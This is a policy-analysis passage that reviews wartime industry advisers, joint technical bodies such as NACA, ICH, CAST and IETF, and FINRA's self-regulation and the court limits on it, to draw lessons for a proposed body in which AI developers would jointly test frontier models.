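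The office wanted to hear from the industries directly, so the steel companies and then the oil companies formed committees at its request. TIME reported that the committees followed the model of the war service committees of 1918. Officials welcomed them because the heads of the companies attended in person, whereas trade associations had sent economists and figureheads. But chief executives can also commit their companies on the spot, so their meetings make it easier to strike illegal bargains as well as to gather information.

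Many manufacturers were afraid to attend committee meetings because of Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and distrusted such gatherings. Attorney General Robert Jackson announced that the department would not prosecute committees that the production office had approved. In exchange, the division would investigate at once if the officials responsible for prices certified that they suspected collusion. TIME called the arrangement a rebuke to Arnold. Arnold kept making his case in public, and in *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency* (1941) he presented antitrust law as the government's main tool for removing restraints on production and said the defence effort needed it more than ever. *The Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* cites Britain as a warning, quoting a June 1940 complaint in *The Economist* about industries "ruled feudally from above by the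 business firms already established in it".

By the 1950s, the Justice Department's conditions for industry committees were that a government official should chair each meeting, the government should set the agenda, someone should keep full minutes, and the committee should only give advice. These conditions are a sensible response to side deals, which the models of expert advice leave out. Competitors who cannot choose the topic have a harder time turning a discussion of steel supplies into one about steel prices. Minutes give prosecutors a record to examine, although they do not cover what members say to each other outside meetings. An agency that receives only advice can reject it.

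None of these conditions helps when all the members want the same thing, or when nobody at the agency can tell good advice from bad. They also depend on an independent chair. A dollar-a-year man counted as a government official, so an executive on loan from one steel company could in principle have chaired a meeting of the other steel companies.

### The Truman Committee's objections

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, worried from the start about who would benefit from rearmament. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, he warned against awarding contracts in a way that would "make the big men bigger" while small businesses closed. There was some evidence to support his concern. *The Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* quotes a finding that several thousand contractors shared only a quarter of defence supply contracts by volume. In March 1941 the Senate created a special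 committee to investigate the defence programme and made Truman its chairman.

On 15 January 1942, five weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the committee reported that the Office of Production Management's "mistakes of commission have been legion" and that its failures to act had been worse. It was especially critical of the dollar-a-year men, the executives whom companies lent to the government. Glotzer (1942), a Trotskyist writer with no sympathy for the companies, quotes the committee's view that these firms gained benefits that were less tangible. A firm might, for example, learn early what the government planned to buy, or have a friend in the office that decided who got scarce metal.

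Glotzer also recounts the committee's findings on copper, lead and zinc. Producers had held back increases in output to get higher prices, and the government later agreed to pay 42% more for copper and 33% more for zinc. The producers' profits rose by 30% in the first nine months of 1941 compared with the same period in 1940. If Glotzer reports the findings fairly, they show that companies exploited the government's need, but not that executives on loan arranged it. Most of this also happened before the United States entered the war, when the companies were under less pressure to put the country first.

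Roosevelt had seen the senators' report in advance and, before its release, abolished the Office of Production Management. He replaced it with the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, who had been running another of the supply agencies. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) end on 14 January, the day before the senators reported.

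Nelson defended the dollar-a-year men on 28 January, telling the committee that it was frightening away businessmen he badly needed and that their knowledge of industry was essential, according to a photograph caption held by the Truman Library (1942). TIME noted that these men took the government's symbolic dollar while "still drawing industry's thousands". The government could instead have hired them at a government salary and had them cut ties with their companies, but few executives would have accepted such a large drop in pay, and Nelson wanted them immediately. His argument was strong in January 1942, but it rested on urgency, so it grew weaker as the war went on and the government had time to train its own staff.

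The most specific accusation came a few weeks later from inside the board. Robert Guthrie resigned that spring because he believed dollar-a-year men were slowing the conversion of civilian factories to war work. The Truman Committee devoted a separate part of its report to his charges, which concerned consumer durables in particular, according to a catalogue entry from the U.S. Senate (1942). TIME's *U.S. At War* likened the affair to a remark in *The Economist* that British businessmen in government tended to "see the pain more clearly than the necessity".

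The remark describes a bias that even an honest person can have. An executive from a refrigerator company would know exactly what the company would lose by shutting down a production line, including which workers would leave and which customers might never return. He would know much less about what the army would lose by waiting another month. Recusing himself from contracts with his own company would not have removed this bias, because he would have sympathized just as much with other refrigerator makers. An engineer on loan from an AI developer might likewise give great weight to the harm a delayed release would do to the model's developer, even if that developer was a competitor.

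In January 1942 the government formed a joint subcommittee from the car industry's business and labour advisory committees to work on conversion to war production, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1942). Union members knew the factories nearly as well as the managers did and had less reason to protect the companies' civilian sales, though they had reason to fear layoffs. This made them closer to Krishna and Morgan's informed adviser with opposing interests than most outsiders could be. The car makers stopped building civilian cars the following month. The subcommittee may have helped, but by then the government was also ordering the change.

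The executives kept their posts, and the Truman Committee continued until 1948, holding 432 public hearings. Estimates say it saved $10–15 billion on a budget of $360,000, but nobody can check such figures closely because they depend on guesses about what contractors would have done without the committee. Nelson, who had complained about the committee, later found it useful. When his board was in dispute with the military, he would leak the issue to the committee, and the investigation that followed encouraged the military to cooperate. The board needed people from industry and could not easily police them, so it helped that the committee did not depend on them.

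### Sharing the recipe for rubber

Synthetic rubber is an example of what competitors can gain by sharing knowledge. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the country needed a substitute within months to make tyres. The government paid for plants run by oil, chemical and rubber companies. Under agreements with the government, the companies shared patents and technical data, so an improvement at one plant could spread to others.

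The companies had less to lose by sharing than they would have in an ordinary market. The government owned the plants, bought the output and wanted a standard product, so a company could help a competitor without losing customers to it. Sharing production methods also helps a cartel less than sharing prices does. But the companies all expected to compete again after the war, so each had some reason to keep its most promising ideas to itself.

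AI developers could pool knowledge in a similar way if they shared their methods for testing models but not for building them. A new way to detect whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful to every tester and reveals little about a product. But nobody would be buying the developers' whole output, so a company with a better test might still keep it to itself and advertise its models as safer.

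### When the emergency has no end

During the Korean War, the United States again brought executives into government without a normal salary. Officials now called them "WOCs", for "without compensation". Many of the positions remained in the mid-1950s, after the fighting had ended, and congressional committees held hearings on what the executives and the industry advisory groups around them were doing. Critics complained, much as Truman had, that executives were helping to decide matters that affected the companies still paying them, and that the public often did not know who these executives were.

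This time Congress relied mainly on disclosure, requiring the government to publish the names and business interests of unpaid executives in the defence agencies. Journalists and competitors could then look for conflicts of interest that an agency had missed or chosen to ignore, but they still had to prove that a decision had been wrong. The rules for committees later contributed to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972.

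The wartime case for lending executives to government assumed that they would return to their companies. In 1919 they largely did, because the War Industries Board closed within weeks of the armistice. During the Cold War, no similar event marked when borrowed staff should leave, and an agency that had come to rely on them had little reason to replace them. Frontier AI has no such event either, so a government that borrows experts from developers would have to set a departure date itself and start training replacements before then.

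## How have joint technical and safety bodies worked in peacetime?

In peacetime, competing firms have often helped governments with technical work that was narrower than the war boards' work. Three joint bodies, on aircraft research, drug testing and airline accidents, have records long enough to judge. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers agree on internet standards, is a useful comparison because it reserves no seats for governments.

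| Body | Members | Who decides | Who pays | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), 1915–1958 | Officials, military officers and private citizens; company engineers on some subcommittees | The main committee | Congress, plus fees from firms for tests | More than 16,000 research reports | Fell behind Germany on jets and supersonic flight |
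| International council on drug-testing rules (ICH), from 1990 | Drug regulators and industry associations | All members by consensus; if that fails, regulators vote on guidelines | Members, through fees | Nearly 70 guidelines by its 30th anniversary | Critics say it lowered some requirements |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), from 1997 | US agencies, airlines, rival manufacturers and unions | Members by consensus | Each member, for its own measures | 65 safety projects by 2007 | Calculated its own success |
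| IETF, from 1986 | Anyone who takes part, mostly company staff by 2001 | Working groups by "rough consensus", subject to review | Participants and their employers | Internet standards | Slowed down as commercial stakes rose |

### Aircraft makers and the public wind tunnels

Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) when American aviation lagged behind Europe's. The members of its main committee served without pay and oversaw a staff of engineers with their own laboratories. *Model Research* (Roland, 1985) traces the NACA's history mainly from the headquarters records. NASA, the NACA's successor, employed Roland to write the book, and he admits that wanting to prove his independence may have made him too critical.

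Between the world wars, the NACA kept aircraft makers off its main committee. In 1927 Edward Warner, a navy official who had once worked for the NACA, proposed adding three or four people from industry to the senior technical committees. George Lewis, who ran its research, objected that the committees would become unwieldy and that he knew no fair way to divide the seats among firms. His view prevailed, and company engineers mostly stayed on the subcommittees. The main exception was the committee on materials, because hardly anyone outside industry understood aircraft metals.

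To learn what firms needed, the NACA also invited manufacturers, officers and academics to its Virginia laboratory once a year from 1926, showed them its work and asked for suggestions. The navy and the manufacturers both wanted help with exposed engines, which created a lot of drag but needed airflow to stay cool. NACA engineers began testing metal covers, or cowlings, in a new wind tunnel in July 1927, and by the end of the year they were sending plans to manufacturers for comment. Their design cut drag by 60% and raised speed by 14%, and an aircraft fitted with it set a transcontinental record in February 1929.

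The NACA chose not to patent the cowling, and manufacturers around the world adopted it. British engineers had developed a simpler ring for the same purpose at about the same time, so the NACA's claims to credit caused resentment, and the dispute ended in court. But the case shows that a public laboratory can get useful guidance from competing firms without giving them a vote, since the firms told the NACA which problem mattered and it shared the solution with all of them.

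Access was still unequal. Large companies could more easily afford to send people to the conferences, where they heard results months before publication. In the 1930s the NACA also began testing individual companies' designs for twice the estimated cost. The company had to deposit this amount and supply the model, and the NACA could publish the results if it thought this was in the national interest. Roland argues that these terms favoured large manufacturers, which could more easily pay the fee and risk exposing a new idea. Some laboratory staff thought two of these manufacturers, Martin and Boeing, were abusing their access.

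The NACA's worst failure came before manufacturers had much formal power over it. After the Second World War, a Senate committee under James Mead criticised its "timidity" in not asking for enough money before the war, while Germany built better research facilities and moved ahead in jet propulsion. The NACA replied that the armed forces had directed its wartime work and left little room for fundamental research, but its chairman, Jerome Hunsaker, accepted that Germany had been ahead in supersonic, missile and rocket research.

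Keeping firms off the main committee did not ensure that the NACA pursued long-term research. Roland blames its caution partly on its weak political position, which led it to defer to the people who used its research. Those users included the manufacturers, which needed help with the next aircraft they hoped to sell more than with ideas that might be useful in twenty years. A body that keeps firms off its main committee can still neglect long-term work if it depends on them for political support.

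### The dispute over industry seats

By 1944 an airline executive was sitting on the NACA's main committee. In 1945 the NACA set up a consulting committee of aviation company heads, which soon asked for more seats. Arthur Raymond of Douglas Aircraft and R. M. Hazen of General Motors' Allison engine division joined the main committee in 1946, giving industry three of the six seats for people outside government.

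Vannevar Bush, a member who had led the government's wartime research, wrote to Hunsaker to object. He had no doubt that a company man could put his employer's interests aside, but he thought Congress and the public would not believe it without proof. He also worried that too few independent members were left to lead the NACA and its important committees. Hunsaker replied that public service worked badly if requiring disinterested members excluded everyone who understood the problems. He sat on the boards of four companies, three of them on the fringes of aviation. When he wanted to send his letter to all the members, Lewis advised him to remove his defence of the industry members because it "could be used in an investigation".

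Hunsaker had a good argument for consulting the three men, but a weaker one for giving them votes. The NACA had learned about the problem with engine drag by asking manufacturers, and could have kept asking them. Bush overlooked that votes were only one source of influence. Company engineers on the subcommittees could steer future work and learn about research that was still secret or belonged to another firm, so firms also wanted places there. They argued that if Douglas had an engineer on a subcommittee, Lockheed should have one too.

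The NACA refused to treat subcommittee members as representatives of their employers, although it quietly tried to spread the places among companies. Hunsaker called this policy "the fiction of no representation". The policy let the NACA choose the best engineer available instead of whoever a company sent, but it also hid a conflict of interest that the NACA was trying to manage.

In 1945 the NACA and the Army Air Forces began drawing up competing plans for new wind tunnels, each as part of a large centre for research on supersonic flight. Aircraft manufacturers preferred the NACA to run any such centre, but they did not want to oppose the army's plan openly because they depended on army contracts. They also feared that both agencies would take over the development of new aircraft, which the firms regarded as their own business.

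The NACA asked a panel under Raymond, the Douglas vice president, to combine the two plans. The panel recommended building almost everything the NACA and the army had requested, plus tunnels at universities. It estimated the cost at more than $2 billion, which an engineering firm later raised to more than $3 billion. According to Roland, the two agencies won the manufacturers' support by promising them a large share of the facilities at public expense.

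Congress approved less than a tenth of the sum in 1949. It gave the NACA $136 million for three tunnels. The House committee that handled the bill insisted that the tunnels' schedules follow industry's needs. The NACA had hoped to lead the country's supersonic research, but it would now run and staff the tunnels largely as a service to manufacturers.

This was probably not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Congress set the priority openly and for a public reason, since many of the aircraft that needed testing were for the armed forces. The episode still shows that public ownership of a test facility may achieve little if the companies that use it also control its timetable.

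### Drug companies at the table, regulators with the vote

Drug companies used to face different testing rules in each of their main markets. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to bring the rules closer together. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society lists three regulators and three industry associations as the founding members (RAPS, 2016). Experts from the regulators and the industry write guidelines on how to test a drug's safety, effectiveness and quality. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

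The ICH reorganised in October 2015 as an association under Swiss law and changed the word "Conference" in its name to "Council". IFPMA (2015), the drug industry's international federation, said the change would open the ICH to more regulators and to more of the industries its guidelines affect. Membership has since grown, and RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025) lists 25 members and 41 observers, with the Nigerian and South African regulators among the newest members.

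Members of the new association try to reach consensus and vote only in exceptional cases, according to a presentation from the Pan American Health Organization. Only regulators can vote on adopting a guideline. The European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* adds that regulators are then expected to put the guideline into practice. Companies therefore cannot block a guideline that regulators want or adopt one that regulators oppose.

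Companies probably have more influence than this suggests. If votes are rare, most of the bargaining happens while experts, including industry's, are drafting the text. A regulator that wants a stricter test must persuade industry's experts or be willing to force a vote. But the possibility of a vote should make industry more willing to compromise, because a vote would remove any advantage from holding out.

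Critics charge that harmonisation lowered some of the requirements for testing drugs. Suppose one regulator requires a six-month study in animals and another requires twelve months. A company that wants to sell in both markets must run the longer study, so it would save money if both regulators accepted six months. Rivalry between companies does not protect against weaker requirements in this case because all of them gain, and patients, who might object, are not among the founding members.

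Defenders of harmonisation reply that a shorter test is not always weaker. If the last six months of a study almost never reveal a new danger, dropping them spares animals and brings useful drugs to patients sooner. The regulators might also settle on nine months, which would loosen the rule in one country and tighten it in the other. Resolving the argument over any one test would require going through past studies and counting the dangers that appeared only in the later months. The number of guidelines, nearly 70 according to ICH's own anniversary publication (ICH, 2021), does not help resolve it, because regulators and companies can both like a guideline that is too lax.

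### Airlines share what they know about accidents

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its members included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and the rival manufacturers Boeing and Airbus. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in the work, wrote an account of it in AeroSafety World (2007).

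CAST had one co-chair from government and one from industry. Members took part voluntarily, but they sent senior people who could commit their organisations, and they expected one another to carry out what they agreed. To encourage openness, CAST kept members' remarks confidential and shared sensitive data only if the owner agreed.

CAST first studied accidents in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team reviewed ten accident reports from several countries, reconstructed each sequence of events and listed what had gone wrong. It proposed 106 possible measures and scored each for how well it might have prevented the accidents. Another team then assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether it could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. This led to eight projects. CAST later used the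 same method on loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions.

The firms' interests could most easily have affected the result at the feasibility check, because it worked against measures that were expensive or needed new regulation. Matthews defends the check, arguing that the rejected measures would have cost a great deal and added little safety. That may be right, but CAST's own teams had estimated the safety benefits. The unions offered some protection against a biased choice, because pilots understood the technical arguments and had their own lives at stake.

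Matthews reports that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73% by 2007. CAST's own measurement team calculated this figure from a model. The team weighted each accident in its historical records by severity, estimated how much of that risk each project would remove, and tracked how far members had carried out the projects. The result depends heavily on the team's judgement of what each project can prevent. For example, if four of ten equally severe crashes in the records were into the ground, and a warning device would have prevented two of them, installing it on every aircraft would count as a 20% reduction in risk, even in a year when no crash would have occurred without it.

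Later official accounts put the fall at 83% but disagree about its cause. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits CAST's measures. In a document published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" for the fall between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's version is more believable. For example, AeroSafety World (2009) noted that no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever flown into the ground in this way. Airlines might have installed these systems without CAST, though perhaps more slowly.

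Chance may also explain some of the improvement, because CAST started after an unusually bad run of accidents and the next few years would probably have been better anyway. CAST reduced this problem by using accidents from 1987 to 1996 as its baseline instead of only the worst years. The figures are good evidence that flying became safer, but weaker evidence of how much CAST contributed.

CAST's measures also had an unusually strong financial case. CAST estimated that they would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Even a tenth of those savings would total about $870 million over the same period. Members had little reason to resist measures that would save more than they cost, so CAST's record is weaker evidence of how rivals behave when a safety measure would cost them money overall.

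An airline could decline a particular CAST measure, but FAA oversight would make it harder to ignore the risk altogether. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* explains that inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identifies, and can increase surveillance of those that have not.

### Why internet standards took longer

When the IETF began in 1986, most of its participants were academics and government researchers, because companies had little interest in the early internet. Company staff made up about half of the participants by 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Firms came to use the IETF to fight over valuable products. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, both submitted proposals for instant messaging while competing to control the market.

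An IETF working group adopts a proposal by rough consensus, which means that well over half of the active participants support it and the chair judges that the objections have been dealt with. A determined minority can therefore cause a long delay. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Timothy Simcoe (2010) studied how commercial interest affected the time it took to agree on a standard, using records of 2,601 proposals from 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had company email addresses.

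A simple comparison could have been misleading, since groups with many company engineers might also have been working on harder problems. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with IETF papers that describe ideas or experiments without endorsing them. These papers go through the same process as standards, often in the same working group, so a hard problem or a slow chair should delay both. But companies have little reason to fight over a paper that nobody has to follow. If company participation delays standards more than it delays these papers, the likely explanation is a conflict over who will benefit.

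He found that each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard, relative to the other papers. Company participation rose by about 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. The average standard took just over two years.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Simcoe's estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 extra days per percentage point, or from about four months to a year in total. The lowest comes from standards alone, and the highest from a correction for disputed proposals that may have ended up as ordinary papers during the process. When he compared documents within the same working group, he got 5.4 days. The delays were largest for standards close to applications, where companies were launching new products, and small or absent for the older standards that route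 data between networks. This pattern fits his explanation well. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), the *American Economic Review* version, also attributes the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

In Simcoe's model, technology improves while members argue, so a slower decision can produce a better standard, and he does not claim that users were worse off. Delay becomes wasteful when each member wants its own technology to win and the winner cannot easily compensate the others. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had fewer concessions to offer. A company active in several working groups can give way in one in exchange for support in another.

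Eight months would be a serious delay for a body that tests AI models, since Hassabis wants evaluations updated perhaps every quarter. The ICH's regulators can end a deadlock by voting, but the IETF has no public authority that can do so. SAFA, as described so far, would also lack one, and its developers would be arguing over tests that could affect when each can release its next model.

### Does frontier AI resemble the better cases?

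The airlines had a strong reason to cooperate because a crash at one company frightened passengers away from all of them. Operators of nuclear power stations review one another's plants for much the same reason. AI developers share this interest only in part. A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring strict regulation on them all, but after a smaller failure, customers may simply move to a competitor. The victims may also be outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers are attacked with the help of a model. An airline loses its own aircraft and passengers in a crash, but a developer might lose little from such an attack unless a court or legislature made it pay for the damage.

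Aviation also had outcomes that people could count. The *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) records 65 accidents with a combined risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads, counting a crash that kills half the people on board as half a planeload. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of testing. Developers could instead pool reports of less serious incidents, such as a model evading its safeguards during a test. CAST itself began studying incidents to find risks before they led to accidents. A promise of confidentiality like CAST's would probably encourage developers to report, but a public agency would need access to the original data to check the conclusions.

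A government could own the tests for AI, but public ownership would achieve less than it did for aircraft. A wing designed to do well in a wind tunnel is usually a better wing, but a developer can overfit a model to a known test. The government would therefore have to own held-out tests, employ people who could write new ones, and control the testing schedule. Congress did not leave control of the schedule to the NACA in 1949.

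None of these bodies decided whether a particular member could sell its product. Regulators approved drugs outside the ICH, and CAST had no part in certifying aircraft, which the FAA partly delegates to manufacturers' own employees. A body that decides when AI models may be released would give its members a much more direct conflict of interest. The peacetime record therefore supports pooling incident reports and developing tests together more than it supports letting developers vote on one another's releases.

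## How does financial self-regulation work, and what limits do courts set?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can put a member out of business, which the joint bodies for aircraft research, drug testing and airline safety cannot do. Its predecessor failed badly in the 1990s, and American courts are still deciding how much power such a private body may hold.

### How FINRA works

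In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed securities dealers to regulate trading outside the stock exchanges. The following year the dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA. According to a 1996 SEC report, the law requires the association's rules to protect investors and bars them from fixing minimum profits or discriminating unfairly between dealers.

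Membership is compulsory in practice, because a brokerage that FINRA expels has to stop trading securities. The industry funds FINRA, which creates a conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that FINRA deals with this by having more public than industry governors on its board. The paper also mentions a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop conflicts of their own.

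FINRA's examiners inspect its members. If they find a violation, FINRA staff can bring a case before a hearing panel. Under reforms agreed in 1996, a professional hearing officer chairs the panel, but people from the industry still form the majority. A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which invites public comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can later change a rule without FINRA's consent.

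### The missing prices

The NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called market makers competed for orders. Each dealer quoted a "bid", the price at which it would buy a stock, and a higher "ask", the price at which it would sell. Small investors usually bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid, so the gap between those two prices, called the inside spread, was a cost to them. If the spread was $0.25, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250.

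Congress and the SEC expected competition among market makers to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, and because they competed, the law restricted them less than the specialists who handled trading on the exchanges. SEC staff had warned in 1963 that friendly dealers could appear to compete more than they did.

Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of them. If every dealer quotes in quarters, the inside spread cannot fall below $0.25. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads could not explain the pattern.

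The SEC then investigated, taking testimony from traders and reviewing thousands of hours of recorded phone calls. It found that dealers followed a convention of quoting a stock only in quarters of a dollar if its dealers set their own bids and asks at least $0.75 apart. Before May 1994, the convention applied to about 78% of the more than 1,900 domestic stocks on Nasdaq's national list that cost over $10. Senior traders taught it to junior ones. Dealers who broke it could expect hostile phone calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them.

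On Instinet, an anonymous private trading system, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally when trading the same stocks, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best ones on Nasdaq. They could offer better prices on Instinet because those prices did not affect what they had to offer the public.

Some economists doubted that the dealers were colluding. A reply with a very similar title, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to the economic characteristics of the stocks and to "preference trading", in which a broker sends its orders to a favoured dealer, who matches the best quote even if another dealer posted it. A dealer who offers a better price may therefore win few extra orders. In *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, Kandel and Marx (1997) built a model in which competition between such dealers does not necessarily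 push spreads down to cost. But dealers in the model could also avoid odd eighths to coordinate on wider spreads. Preference trading explains well why dealers had little to gain by undercutting one another, but it does not explain why they harassed those who did.

Newspapers reported the original study on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had told dealers at a meeting on 24 May that they should narrow their spreads. But the dealers' costs cannot have halved in a few days, so the earlier spreads were probably wider than their costs required.

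The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had made an express agreement. They may not have needed one, because they dealt with each other every day and could punish anyone who broke the convention.

### What the dealers' association knew

The NASD had heard about the convention years earlier. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, one member called it an "ethic", and the committee decided it was an "internal" matter for a traders' trade association to address. In 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads, but the NASD did not investigate.

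When the 1994 study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the findings. It had a habit of managing research, and one contract with an outside economist let it prevent publication in return for $1,000. The SEC had long counted ethical standards stricter than the law among the benefits of self-regulation, but the "ethic" that Nasdaq traders enforced made trading more expensive for their customers.

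Market makers held most of the seats on the NASD committees that decided which members to charge, judged the cases and ruled on applications to join. These committees also shaped the rules for a system that automatically filled small orders at market makers' posted prices. Market makers disliked the firms that used this system heavily. The NASD subjected some of these firms to special inspections, and its New York committee encouraged close scrutiny of applicants who looked likely to use the system, which sometimes delayed their applications substantially.

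The NASD was more lenient with the dealers. In 1994 firms that used the system filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to trade at their posted prices. An NASD committee ruled out disciplinary action for most of them, using criteria that conflicted with the NASD's own rule. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases for this offence against members that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 in 1995, while the SEC was investigating.

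This nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A statute defined the public interest, the NASD's decisions moved away from it, and market makers had pressed for some of those decisions. But the NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the SEC never had to prove them in a contested case.

The SEC accepted some responsibility too. It had held wide powers to discipline the NASD since 1975, but it opened a formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the study, several lawsuits and a series of press reports. Two academics could find the pattern because they had data on the dealers' quotes. If a body for testing AI models kept all its results confidential, outsiders would be much less likely to notice if its members were too lenient with each other.

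### Repairing the association and its rules

The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 and ordered it to reform. The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries. Its industry committees lost the power to decide whom to charge. The NASD also committed to spending $100 million, most of it over the next five years, on better surveillance and more enforcement staff.

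The SEC itself started one of the rule changes that followed. In September 1995 it proposed rules on how dealers handle orders and display prices, and the NASD then had to change its own rules to match. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Partial Approval* (1997), the NASD filed its draft on 18 November 1996 and amended it on 9 January 1997. The SEC approved part of it the next day, and dealers began following the new requirements in stages from 20 January. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) consider the most significant change to be that Nasdaq's public best quote now included the prices dealers posted on systems such as Instinet. Small investors could therefore benefit from prices that dealers had previously offered only to each other and to large institutions.

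More often, the association proposes the rule. On 5 March 1998, the NASD asked the SEC to permanently expand a rule that let market makers display the number of shares they actually wanted to trade. Until the mid-1990s, they had to offer at least 1,000 shares in the more active stocks. The SEC approved the change 19 weeks later, on 15 July (*Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*, 1998). If a frontier AI body needed similar approval for every new test, it could not meet Hassabis's goal of quarterly updates.

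### Coal, railroads and a brokerage

American courts allow private companies to help an agency regulate, but not to take its place. Lawyers call this limit the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected to giving such power to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. Duncan (2026) quotes this passage in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a federal appeals court opinion on horse racing.

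Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law. Under it, producers could only propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

A law that lets a company share regulatory power with an agency may still be unconstitutional. Congress let Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. The standards affected the freight railroads, whose tracks Amtrak uses and whose trains compete with its own for space. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the arrangement in 2013 because it gave regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015, holding that Amtrak was part of the government. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the law again, holding that due process does not allow a self-interested body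 to regulate its competitors. Giving an AI developers' body official status would therefore not, by itself, solve the due process problem posed by its members' self-interest.

The same court considered FINRA's own powers in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had started a fast-track proceeding that could have led to the expulsion of Alpine, a brokerage. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*, the trial court saw no improper delegation because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions. The D.C. Circuit treated expulsion differently because an expelled firm must close its securities business at once, and a later victory before the SEC cannot undo the damage, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The court barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it.

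This was a preliminary ruling by a divided panel, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that it did not settle Alpine's main constitutional challenges. The court's reasoning could still matter for AI. An order that kept a model off the market for six months might also be reversed too late to help the developer, since competitors could have released better models by then.

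In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a much weaker private role. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that supports affordable service, and a private organisation prepares the financial projections used to set their contributions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the organisation's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections, which have no effect until the FCC accepts them. The Court described the organisation as "just doing arithmetic". A body that decides how much risk from an AI model is acceptable would be making policy, so it could not rely on that description.

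### Who polices the racetrack?

Horse racing has produced the closest recent test of a FINRA-style body. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down because the FTC could review the authority's proposed rules only for consistency with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. Congress then let the FTC change the rules itself. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended law have accepted the authority's rulemaking role.

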